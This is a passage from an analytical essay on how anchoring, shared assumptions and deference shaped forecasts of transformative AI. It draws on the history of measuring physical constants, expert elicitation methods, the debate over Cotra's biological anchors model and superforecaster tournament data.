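| 1947 | Essen | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 1949 | Bergstrand | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 1949 | Aslakson | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| 1950 | Bergstrand | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

The first four measurements lie within 5 km/s of each other, although their stated errors range from 6 to 15 km/s. If the errors were independent and the stated values were standard deviations, the measurements would agree this closely only about one time in a hundred.

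Overconfidence cannot explain why the early measurements of the speed of light disagreed less than their stated errors implied. In *Systematic errors in physical constants*, the statistician W. J. Youden gave the standard explanation of why stated errors are too small. Physicists often calculated them from repeated readings in one laboratory, which cannot reveal a fault that affects every reading. When these faults differ between laboratories, results disagree more than the stated errors imply, as Bailey found.

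Raymond Birge, the physicist who had recommended the 1942 value, explained in 1957 that an investigator whose result is far from the accepted value looks for sources of error until the result comes close to it, and "then he stops!" Suppose the accepted value is 17 km/s too low, and an apparatus has three faults that shift its result by +25, +32 and −17 km/s. The first result is 40 km/s too high. Repairing the first fault leaves it 15 km/s too high, and repairing the second leaves it 17 km/s too low, which matches the accepted value exactly. The physicist then publishes without finding the third fault. Both repairs were legitimate, and only the decision to stop depended on the accepted value.

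A person adjusting a timeline spreadsheet could do the same. If her first result is 2110, she might look for mistakes in her inputs, but if it is 2054, she might not look at all.

Birge had helped to create the agreement he was explaining. Grégis (2019), in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*, credits him with starting, in 1929, the practice of combining the best measurements into recommended values. According to Isaac, Birge had already suggested 299,776 km/s in 1934, before most of the measurements that later seemed to support it. He also produced the small error on the 1935 measurement, by using only the spread of the readings he judged good. The spread of all the readings was 13.3 km/s, which would have put the modern value less than 1.5 standard deviations from the measurement.

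Shared inputs can also make results cluster, even if no one checks them against an accepted value. Henrion and Fischhoff give the well-known case of Robert Millikan, whose 1912 measurement of the electron's charge was wrong by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. Anyone who repeated his method with the same viscosity would have got nearly the same wrong answer. Shared inputs are a less likely explanation for the clustering of speed-of-light measurements, because the eight results Birge considered came from four different experimental methods.

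Richard Feynman told a popular story that later physicists were so reluctant to contradict Millikan's measurement that their own values rose only gradually. SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* checks this story against the published values and finds little support for it. Only two experiments that did not use oil drops seem tied to Millikan's low value, and the error bar of one of them includes the modern value. The story is appealing enough that people repeat it without checking, which is a reason for caution about similar stories about Cotra.

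Engineers helped to expose the error in the accepted speed of light. British radar operators guiding bombers during the war found that Birge's value gave systematically wrong distances and that 299,787.6 km/s worked better. Carl Aslakson, surveying with an American radar system, checked his equipment for faults, then calculated the speed from known distances and got 299,792.4. At the Army Map Service, Mary Jane Camplair had independently analysed the same discrepancy, and her correction implied 299,792.3. They all needed accurate distances, whatever the accepted value was. Timeline forecasters have no similar test for the date of TAI itself, although they can test intermediate quantities such as the growth of computation.

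Physicists now often guard against Birge's problem with blind analysis. They hide the result, for instance by adding a secret number to it, until they have finished looking for errors. In *Physics 403*, BenZvi recommends blind analysis after showing particle measurements that scatter around the previous published value instead of the long-run average.

### Asking experts before they settle on a number

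Risk analysts often need probabilities for events that have rarely or never happened, so they ask experts. Expert elicitation is a structured way to do this, and its designers have tried to stop one starting number from shaping everyone's answer.

An influential early example is NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 study of severe accidents at five nuclear plants. Critics had attacked the way an earlier draft used expert opinion, and the analysts adopted a more formal procedure:

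1. They chose the questions that mattered most to the results, and recruited a panel of experts for each.
2. Specialists in probability trained the experts, warned them about common biases and gave them practice in stating probabilities.
3. Staff presented the evidence on each question, along with different ways to analyse it.
4. The experts went away and prepared their own analyses. They could break a question into whatever parts they thought best.
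5. The panel met again, and the members explained their approaches to each other.
6. An interviewer questioned each expert separately and recorded a probability distribution, with the reasons for it.
7. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights, and the experts reviewed the written record.

The fourth step helps prevent experts from all relying on the same list of causes, as well as the same number, because an expert who draws up her own breakdown may include a cause that the staff forgot. The private interviews reduce pressure to conform, but they come after the discussion, so a persuasive colleague can influence everyone's answer, with no record of what they would have said without him.

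In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), developed by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, experts give numbers before they discuss the question. They first read a shared summary of the evidence. Each then privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, followed by a median and then quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the probability). Starting with the limits is meant to stop experts from fixing on a best guess and adding a little on either side. The facilitator then shows all the distributions together, and the experts discuss why they differ. Finally, they agree on one distribution that a rational and impartial observer might hold after hearing the discussion.

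A group using SHELF therefore has a record of how far each person moved. If five people privately gave medians of 2035, 2045, 2060, 2080 and 2095 for TAI and then agreed on 2052, anyone could see that the private medians behind the final figure spanned 60 years. The weak point is the shared summary, because if it presents one timeline model first and at length, all five have seen the same number before they write anything down.

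In his 2014 review of the field, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, Morgan also recommends asking for the extremes of the range first. The interviewer then asks the expert to imagine that the true value lies beyond them and to explain how that could have happened. If she can think of an explanation, she may widen her range. Morgan is wary of combining experts' judgments into one distribution when they disagree about how the world works, because the average may represent a view none of them holds. He also thinks a good elicitation takes a lot of preparation and that a quick survey is a poor substitute.

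There is less evidence that these protocols work than their wide use might suggest. Reviews of laboratory studies have found that advice to widen ranges, repeated feedback and similar techniques reduce overconfidence without eliminating it. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman reported in 2004 that people were less overconfident when they gave the low and high ends of a range as separate judgements. But Richard Block and David Harper found in 1991 that people who first wrote down a best guess were better calibrated, whereas the argument for starting with the limits implies they should be worse. Nobody can check most of the NUREG-1150 probabilities, because the accidents they describe have not happened.

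Careful procedure doesn't make experts independent, either. The joint European and American nuclear study used a protocol partly based on NUREG-1150, yet its dispersion panel had an average error correlation of 0.55. Its experts had learned from the same literature before anyone interviewed them. Private interviews can prevent experts from copying each other, but can't remove an assumption they all absorbed years earlier.

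### Comparing models side by side

A common reference can also reveal disagreement. Since the 1990s, climate modelling centres have run the same experiments on their own models in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project. Because every centre doubles or quadruples carbon dioxide from the same starting level, differences in the results must come from the models or from natural variability, and scientists can trace much of the difference to specific causes, such as how the models represent clouds.

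This exercise did not make the models' results converge. The range of their climate sensitivities widened from about 2.1–4.7°C in the project's fifth round to about 1.8–5.6°C in the sixth, where several models exceeded the upper limit Charney had published forty years earlier. The IPCC still narrowed its own range in 2021, because it relied on the other evidence and did not treat the spread of models as a measure of uncertainty.

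Some modellers do adjust their models to get an expected result. In 2020, Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described how they had lowered the sensitivity of a Max Planck Institute for Meteorology model to match the warming observed since the nineteenth century. The match is therefore not independent evidence that the model is right. Unlike Birge's investigator, Mauritsen and Roeckner published what they had done, so others can take it into account.

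Sharing data works similarly to sharing an experiment. De Pryck and Hulme cite a 2018 project in which Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams of analysts the same data set and asked them whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. If only one team had published, its readers would not have known how much the answer depended on the method.

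For AI timelines, the equivalent would be several separately built models that answered the same question under the same assumptions. Cotra's spreadsheet allows a much narrower comparison, because users vary the inputs but all keep her equations.

A large collection of models may contain less independent evidence than it appears to. Climate modelling centres borrow code from each other, and new models often inherit parts from old ones. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 climate models were worth only about eight independent ones. By the formula for the effective number of forecasters, an average error correlation of just 0.09 would reduce 24 models to about eight. Comparing models can't reveal a mistake they all share. For example, two separately built timeline models that both used Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power would share any error in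 it.

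## What the biological anchors debate argued about and left out

Forecasters have argued about Cotra's model in public since 2020, and some have described how it affected their own timelines. This record over-represents people who read closely and like to argue, because someone who picked up "2050" from a summary had little reason to write about it.

### The dispute over influence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, attacked the method in 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an essay written as a series of invented conversations. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever people can.) Among other things, he thought the alternatives and warnings Cotra had included with her estimate would probably lead people "to give more authority to the whole thing".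 He believed that someone facing that much uncertainty should throw the calculation out and start again.

Yudkowsky also distrusted the date. Platt's law, a half-joking rule, holds that every forecast puts strong AI about thirty years away, and Cotra's median was about that far off. He suspected that her many adjustable inputs had let her arrive at the date that felt right, much as Birge's physicist stopped looking for errors once his result matched the accepted one. Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that past forecasts fit the law only loosely. A commenter then fitted a line to a collection of them, which gave more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020. When the commenter dropped all predictions later than 2100, the forecasts fit the law better, with a median of 25 years out. None of this reveals much about how Cotra reached her date, since "a few decades"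 is a natural answer for anyone who expects TAI but can't see it coming yet.

Karnofsky's main defence was that the model bounds timelines without pinpointing them. By the time a developer can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, somebody will probably have done that or found a cheaper way, so the model's date is a soft upper limit. People who already expected TAI soon for reasons unrelated to biology had no need to change their forecasts. He was addressing readers who started out feeling that TAI was nowhere close.

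Cotra's text only partly supports him. In a passage he quotes, she recommended treating her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", neither especially conservative nor especially aggressive. She accepted that her estimates could be too late if there was a cheaper route, but thought other distortions might make them too early. A reader who took 2050 as a best guess was therefore doing what she had recommended and had done herself.

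Some defenders credited the model with pulling people the other way, toward earlier dates. Someone who assumes that AI needs at least as much computation as the brain or evolution used may expect TAI after 2100 without checking when that much computation will become affordable. Cotra put almost 80% probability on TAI before 2100, so such a reader would have had to move their estimate earlier.

### What readers reported

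Karnofsky's median was forty years away, ten years later than the model's. He also knew several people who, from their own reading of the same analysis, had medians fifteen years away or less. In a reply in the comments on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, someone who appears to be Karnofsky says that Cotra's work lengthened his timelines by weakening some biological arguments for early dates, but may have shortened other people's. The model did not change another commenter's view. GPT-3 had already changed his mind, and he thought the model needed a lot of assumptions to reach a weak conclusion.

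The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. He gave this account on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of Yudkowsky's 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. Yudkowsky asked why, if the method could give 2030 as easily as 2050, Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first and the inputs afterwards. Kokotajlo thought playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure. He agreed that people generally fit models to what they already believe.

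If Yudkowsky is right that the spreadsheet returns its user's prior opinion, the fear he expressed in 2021 needs adjusting. The spreadsheet can't move users towards 2050, but it can make their opinions look better supported than they are.

Close readers' medians ranged from 2030 to about 2060, a wider spread than a strong pull towards 2050 would produce. But most of these readers did not give their earlier estimates, so we can't tell how far they moved. None described moving to an earlier date from one beyond 2100, so the claim that the model shortened timelines for such people rests on what its defenders expected of others.

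### Whether it guided funding

Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2022 that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Yudkowsky (2025), in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, claimed that beliefs like Cotra's had controlled Open Philanthropy's grants. He wrote that its staff had told him in person to expect funding decisions based on roughly her view. Cotra's announcement had said that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view.

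Several people disputed his account. The philosopher William MacAskill's impression was that people around the foundation generally expected TAI sooner than the report forecast. Toby Ord, another philosopher, described a 2017 exercise in which eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute drew their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. These show that an early date was the ordinary view in at least one influential group, but they predate the report by three years, so they can't show its effect on anyone.

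One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wrote that many of the foundation's staff gave extra attention to scenarios with short timelines because they thought they could do more good there. If so, the grants are poor evidence of when the foundation expected TAI, since a funder can think it will probably come in 2050 and still spend most of the money preparing for 2035. Neither side analyzed the grants, and all these accounts are recollections by people with some stake in the answer.

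Another commenter recalled a private talk in 2018 by two people close to the foundation. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that speaking openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. If many people did the same, a newcomer in 2020 could read a long public case for 2050 but see very little of the private support for earlier dates. She would have overestimated the agreement on 2050 even if the number had not anchored her own estimate.

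### Critics who accepted the model's terms

*AI timelines by bio anchors* (Aldred, 2022) lists the debate's summaries, critiques and rebuttals. Three of the titles concern the evolution anchor, which invites comment because nematode worms account for nearly all of its computation, and one concerns the lifetime anchor. Together, these two anchors carried 15% of Cotra's weight. Astral Codex Ten reports that the model's dates barely change if you delete every biological anchor except the medium-horizon one, because the high and low ones cancel out. No title on the list mentions algorithmic progress, training data or the length of training runs, though some of the works discuss algorithms.

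Kokotajlo's *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks what people could build with the ideas of 2020 and twelve orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 used, or about 10^35 FLOP. Cotra's medians and weights for her biological anchors gave roughly a 50% chance that this would be enough. Kokotajlo thought her distribution should be substantially lower. If the true requirement were 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^35, and compute grew 3.6x a year, the date would come about seven years earlier.

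He called the essay the closest thing to a public rebuttal that he had written, but he also called Cotra's report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines and argued that everyone should derive their dates from some version of it. His disagreement moved forecasters' dates further apart, but they still used the same variables.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2022 that the model mostly repackaged the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper, even re-running evolution eventually becomes affordable. This overstates the role of hardware for the nearer dates. Over 21.6 years, prices that halve every 2.5 years supply only about 2.6 of the twelve orders of magnitude, and spending and algorithms supply the rest. The objection is stronger for the later part of Cotra's distribution, after spending has reached its ceiling.

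Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the model was overconfident because it treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as single fixed values. He wanted distributions that could change over time. If effective compute is equally likely to grow by 2.5x, 3.6x or 10.7x a year, a gap of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 30, 22 or 12 years to close. The median is the same as with a fixed 3.6x, but the chance of TAI within twelve years rises from zero to one in three. Cotra's range of 22 orders of magnitude for the computation required made the forecast look very uncertain, and may have hidden how little uncertainty she had allowed in the growth rates.

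Before Cotra's hypotheses were public, another critic had questioned how she combined them. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors* describes an April 2020 review in which the economist David Roodman's main criticism was of her "ecumenical" approach. The page also gives the Bayesian rule for combining two normal distributions of the same quantity, which weights each by its precision. For estimates of 10^32 and 10^37 FLOP, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, the rule gives 10^34.5 with a standard deviation of 2.1 orders, whereas an equal mixture has the same centre and a standard deviation of 3.9. The rule suits independent measurements of one thing, but Cotra's hypotheses are closer to rival theories, of which at most one is right, so I find her mixture easier to defend.

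### Critics who rejected the terms

Yudkowsky thought that no correction to the inputs would help, because they described the wrong thing. He argued that AI designers use computation so differently from evolution or a brain that the biological totals can't be used to predict when they will build AGI. His analogy was that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody predicts that AGI will arrive in the year when a computer can draw 20 watts. He also thought the first AGI might not have the properties that Cotra's inputs measure.

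In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky accepted the comparison and said that for power to be worth forecasting, AI performance would have to improve systematically as useful power increased, with insect-like abilities, for example, appearing at about an insect's power use. He thought computation came much closer to meeting such conditions. He also denied that the method depended on deep learning remaining the paradigm, since a new one would only mean that TAI needed less compute than the bound.

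Later events favour Karnofsky and Cotra's view that computation was worth measuring. In its 2026 retrospective, Astral Codex Ten judged that progress since 2020 had come from computation, and that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred. But later events also favour Yudkowsky's view that the forecast was too late. He had argued that TAI would come early either way, because if deep learning would only pay off in the 2050s, researchers would find something else first. Most forecasters have since moved their estimates earlier, though because deep learning did better than expected. TAI has not arrived, so his view can only be compared with current opinion.

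I think a commenter called greghb made a more useful objection than either of these, because he named a specific missing factor. GPT-3 learned by predicting the next word, and there is plenty of text for that. But he argued that nobody knew what data or practice environments would teach a system everything TAI requires, so a lack of them could delay TAI as much as a lack of computation could. Kokotajlo replied that a company spending $10 billion on a training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years to produce the data. He added that Cotra had already assigned a 10% probability to no amount of computation being enough, perhaps half of it for data problems. Anyone who disagreed could enter a different figure, such as 25%, in the spreadsheet.

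But greghb was asking for an analysis of what it would take to get the right data, and he objected to leaving it in an "everything else" parameter. The students with the pruned fault trees had an "everything else" row too. Raising the parameter from 10% to 25% lowers the chance of TAI by 2052 from 50% to about 42%, but only by assuming that TAI doesn't arrive this century in any of the added cases. A shortage of data might instead delay TAI by ten years, which the parameter can't represent.

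Karnofsky later called this one of the most compelling objections, stronger than the points Yudkowsky had focused on, and agreed that the report should have said more about it. He remained sympathetic to the report's dates, partly because several decades seemed long enough for well-funded companies to solve the problem. That judgement may be right, but it does not come from the model.

### Factors without a row

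Cotra's growth rates also left out the effect of AI on its own progress. If AI systems do part of the research on algorithms, effective compute grows faster, which produces better systems, which do more of the research. Suppose effective compute starts out growing 3.6x a year, and AI's help increases the number of orders of magnitude gained per year by 10% annually. The twelve-order gap then closes in about 12 years instead of nearly 22.

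Tom Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in a model he published in 2023. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. An engineer who worked on the model wrote in a comment on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. The feedback was therefore missing for about fifteen months inside the foundation and more than two years in public.

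Neither Cotra's model nor Davidson's had an input for the length of training runs. A company that trains on the same chips for six months instead of three gets twice the computation, and companies did lengthen their runs. Whether this is an omission depends on what "spending" means. Run length needs its own input if spending means the cost of buying the chips. If it means the cost of renting them for one run, a longer run already costs more, so the spending input could have covered it.

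### The default for algorithmic progress

The most consequential error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which the model included as a separate input. Astral Codex Ten reprints the section in which Cotra set the default for this input. She began it by warning that she had done very little research on the subject and had spent less time on it than on any of the other three main components of the model.

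Cotra's main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019 until each performed as well as AlexNet, the leading model of 2012, on a standard set of labelled photographs called ImageNet. The 2019 model needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. The paper also reported a halving time of about 13 months for a class of optimisation problems. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, from 2013, but most of it predated the boom in deep learning and she did not examine it in detail. Someone familiar with it told her it suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months.

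She then lengthened the halving time to two to three years for most of the biological anchors. She reasoned that researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark with a clear score, but nobody could yet do that for TAI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. She described the published halving times as "anchoring points" that she had adjusted upward, said there was "massive room for judgment", and expected many readers to change her assumptions.

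That closely matches anchoring and adjustment, except that she adjusted in the wrong direction. Her default implies improvement of about 1.3x a year, while the ImageNet study implies about 1.7x. Epoch AI later estimated the real figure at about 3x, a halving time of under eight months. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of the difference to the choice of task. Measured progress can vary tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching AlexNet had become easy.

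People challenged Cotra's forecast rate of progress. One commenter noticed that it was much slower than the rate in the ImageNet study, which had also found faster progress for some language and game-playing systems. But he partly accepted her reasons for caution. In 2022, nostalgebraist complained that she had based the forecast on one paper about image classifiers and had spent her time on the wrong things. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data than Cotra, correctly predicted faster progress.

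That same year, Cotra moved her median estimate for TAI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from roughly 15% to 35%. *Ajeya Cotra*, an index of Astral Codex Ten's posts about her, quotes the blog's explanation that the change came partly from reading Davidson's framework. She listed several reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Davidson's own model then kept a rate of algorithmic progress about as slow as hers.

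### Reworking the twelve-order gap

In 2025, John Crox compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's data. Astral Codex Ten used his work the following year to check Cotra's. She and Davidson had been close on spending and on the price of computation, but had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year when it actually grew about 10.7x. (By coincidence, 3.6x is also the measured growth in computation alone, before any gain from algorithms.)

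We can see how much each error matters by assuming a requirement of 10^35 FLOP and correcting the errors one at a time. The second and third rows keep the growth in computation that Cotra's total implies, about 2.8x a year.

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's default (algorithms 1.3x a year) | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| ImageNet study's rate, without her adjustment (1.7x) | 4.7x | 18.0 |
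| Epoch AI's rate for algorithms (3.0x) | 8.3x | 13.1 |
| Epoch AI's rates for algorithms and computation | 10.7x | 11.7 |

The date moves from the early 2040s to about 2032. Algorithms account for 8.5 of the roughly ten years, and longer runs and smaller errors for the rest. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, which includes the feedback from AI research, he got 2030.

The correction assumes that growth continues at the measured rate. If prices still halve every 2.5 years, spending and run length together must grow about 120,000-fold by 2032. At Cotra's starting price, GPT-3's computation cost about $1 million, so a run in 2032 would cost around $120 billion, not far below her ceiling of 1% of GDP. A requirement much above 10^35 would push spending to that ceiling, and growth would then slow sharply.

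Whether Cotra's median was wrong by a decade or two also depends on what she was forecasting. Astral Codex Ten describes it as a date for AGI and considers it about twenty years too late. Matthew Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky in December 2025, pointed out that Cotra had defined TAI by world economic growth of 20–30% a year. He still found a median of around 2050 reasonable under that definition, and gave 2045 as his own.

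### Missing data or anchoring

A lack of data explains much of the original mistake. Cotra had one recent study, and copying its rate exactly would have recovered only about 3.6 of the 8.5 years. Those 3.6 years came from her judgement that TAI would be harder to improve than image recognition. Staying closer to the published rate would have helped, so anchoring on the study cannot have made her estimate too slow.

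Some readers suspect that Cotra chose the final date first, and that if she had estimated algorithmic progress correctly, she would have changed something else to keep the answer respectable. They have some grounds, since her 2022 revision moved in the same direction as opinion around her, and she attributed it mostly to further thought and conversation, not to events. But her forecasts for spending and prices held up well, which would be surprising if she had been adjusting the inputs to reach 2050.

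It's harder to explain why the number lasted. By 2022 there was enough evidence for Hobbhahn to call it too slow, yet Davidson's 2023 model still used a similar value. Readers may have adjusted too little from Cotra's default. They may also have found her argument for caution persuasive, as the commenter who noticed the discrepancy partly did, or kept her value so that they could compare results, as climate modellers did with RCP8.5. We can't tell these explanations apart because hardly anyone wrote down a rate before seeing hers. Hadshar (2023) reports in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* that superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy on short-range questions, gave substantially different answers on algorithmic efficiency when a tournament asked about it separately.

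I think inattention explains more of the delay than anchoring does. If anchoring were the cause, people would have reconsidered the number and moved it too little, but in much of the debate nobody reconsidered it at all. From the experiments on fault trees, we would expect people to neglect a factor that was missing from the list, but this one was listed with a warning from the author, and critics still wrote more about evolution.

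## Surveys and tournaments on the range of timeline views

Surveys and forecasting tournaments reach some people who read Cotra's report but never joined the published debate about it, and others who had never heard of her model.

### Whom forum users deferred to

In October 2022, 91 users of LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum answered a survey about deference on AI timelines. They ranked the three people or sources they deferred to most, and could name themselves if they relied on their own judgement. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to*, the post that advertised the survey, called timelines a particularly worrying case of people not making clear whose views they were repeating.

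Respondents named Cotra and themselves most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano followed, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below these four. Giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third changed the order but not the overall pattern.

The organisers also tallied the answers with Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report grouped together, because their views depended on similar assumptions. Hadshar quotes passages from the report that show Cotra relied on Christiano's summary of one of her two sources on algorithmic progress. Someone who defers to Cotra first and Christiano second is therefore not relying on two fully independent sources.

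How much people seem to rely on the same sources depends heavily on whether the names are grouped. Suppose 25% of people defer mainly to Cotra, 10% to each of the next four, 25% to themselves, and the rest to many different people. These shares are invented, but they fit the reported pattern. Two people picked at random would have about a 10% chance of deferring to the same person. If Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano count as one source, the chance is about 22%. The true figure is probably in between, since Karnofsky's own median was ten years later than the model's.

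Anyone could answer the survey, so its 91 respondents may not represent the forums, let alone everyone who makes decisions based on timelines. Respondents also had to decide for themselves how much checking turns deference into an independent view. One later said they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from being around a group of people and absorbing their beliefs. They named Cotra's 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo's five or seven years as influences, and wrote that "the vibes have trickled down to me". Those forecasts are so far apart that they would have pulled a forecaster toward different dates.

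The organisers asked for names, not dates, so their results are good evidence that many people in this group looked to Cotra for guidance, but can't show whether the group's timelines had moved closer together. It is also unclear which date her followers were adopting, because she had changed her median from 2050 to 2040 two months earlier. One commenter pointed out that Epoch AI, which had also compared forecasts, gave less weight to Cotra, and more to Metaculus and the forecasting team Samotsvety, than the survey's respondents had.

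### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and could win prizes for good written explanations. The organisers used reciprocal scoring for questions about the distant future, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This could make forecasts more alike, because a well-known published date is an obvious guess at what others will say.

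Three of the tournament's questions were close to inputs in Cotra's model, though the tournament did not cover the whole model. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers to these questions into Cotra's spreadsheet and left her distribution for the required computation unchanged. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
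| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (her 2022 figure) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time for the price of computation | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Doubling time for that cost | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time for computation needed, from better algorithms | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

(Cotra's reasoning gave a doubling time of two years for spending until 2040 and slower growth afterwards. Hadshar uses 2.5 years for the whole period, which Cotra accepted.)

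With these inputs, the model gives much later dates. The "aggressive" and "conservative" rows below use the ends of the superforecasters' own 90% ranges.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's best guess | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

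A companion post, *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), gives the median as about 2080. The later date fits the model's probabilities better, because a straight line between 35% by 2070 and 60% by 2100 reaches 50% in 2088.

Hadshar found that most of the difference came from the slower growth in spending, followed by the slower fall in prices. It may seem odd that faster algorithmic progress did not make up for these, but Cotra's model limits the total gain from algorithms. To see the effect, assume that TAI needs 10^35 FLOP and that algorithms can reduce this at most a thousandfold. (The thousandfold limit is chosen for illustration, and the calculation ignores progress in algorithms before 2024.)

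With the superforecasters' figures, a training run in 2024 can use about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 9.6 orders of magnitude too few for TAI. Algorithmic progress closes three of these within 16 years and then reaches its limit. Falling compute prices and rising spending together close only 0.11 a year, so the other 6.6 take about 60 years, which puts TAI in the mid-2080s. With Cotra's inputs, the gap in 2025 is only 7.4 orders of magnitude and closes in about 20 years, before algorithmic progress reaches its limit.

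Replacing the superforecaster inputs with Cotra's one at a time would bring the date in this example forward by about 26 years for spending growth, about 18 for the price trend, and about 20 for the larger starting run she expected in 2025.

The two sets of inputs measure slightly different things. The tournament asked for a chip's retail price, whereas Cotra allowed for the discounts that big companies get. She also assumed that the most expensive runs would remain unpublished, a possibility the superforecasters did not mention. On algorithms, the tournament asked about ImageNet, and Cotra had assumed slower progress for TAI than for such narrow tasks. To allow for this, Hadshar tried lengthening the superforecasters' halving time from 1.6 to 2.72 years, but the results barely changed. In the simple calculation, algorithms would then take 27 years instead of 16 to reach their limit, but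 prices and spending would still need 60 years to change enough.

The superforecasters' spending forecast soon proved too low. Their $35 million for 2024 was already below the $60 million that Epoch AI estimated for 2023, and their growth rate implied only about $300 million for the largest AI experiment in 2050. They did better on algorithms, where their halving time of 1.6 years was closer than Cotra's default to the roughly nine months that Epoch AI estimated from past data in December 2022. Their later date therefore combined a better estimate of algorithmic progress with a worse estimate of spending, the input that mattered most, so it was not a more accurate correction of Cotra's.

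Another post by Hadshar quotes one team's summary of its discussion, which shows where the spending forecasts came from. Forecasters with low estimates applied a modest multiplier to what projects cost at the time, while the team described the others as "higher estimates that follow Cotra". Both groups had a reference point, and the tournament doesn't show what they would have forecast without one.

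### What the superforecasters said directly

The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of TAI by 2070 when the organisers asked them directly, while Cotra's model produced 35% from their inputs. Answers to related questions help to explain the gap.

| What has to happen | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2070 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 1% | 20.5% | – | 74.8% |
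| Computation for TAI becomes affordable (Cotra's model, superforecasters' inputs) | 3% | 20% | 35% | 60% |
| Cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or has a comparable effect (AGI) | – | – | 13% | – |
| World GDP exceeds its previous peak by more than 15% (TAI) | – | – | 3.75% | 3% |

The second row gives the chance that somebody can afford the necessary computation, which differs slightly from the chance that TAI has arrived. Cotra thought the two would roughly match for dates 10 to 50 years away. For later dates, she expected her model's probabilities to be too low, because researchers might by then have found another route to TAI.

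For the last row, the organisers defined TAI by economic growth. They set a lower threshold than the roughly 32% a year that Cotra's definition implies, so a stricter growth requirement can't explain the gap. The superforecasters doubted that AI would cause such growth at all. Their probability for AGI was about a third of the model's probability for affordable computation, and their probability for 15% growth was less than a third of their probability for AGI. The second drop involves doubts about the economy, which no estimate of computation can settle. This split is only a rough guide, because the figures are medians from separate questions.

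The direct questions also came from a follow-up survey, run between November 2022 and February 2023, in which respondents weren't rewarded for accuracy and didn't work in teams. Seventy-eight superforecasters answered the question on TAI. Hadshar checked whether the difference in respondents mattered by using inputs only from people who had also completed the follow-up, and the model gave the same 35%.

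The superforecasters' answers were too inconsistent to support a precise figure. Their median chance of 15% growth by 2100 was lower than their median chance of it by 2070, which is impossible for a consistent forecaster. About 26% of them gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, yet about 38% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arise within 50 years. When the tournament defined "advanced AI" by four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and a classic Atari game, their median date for it was 2060.

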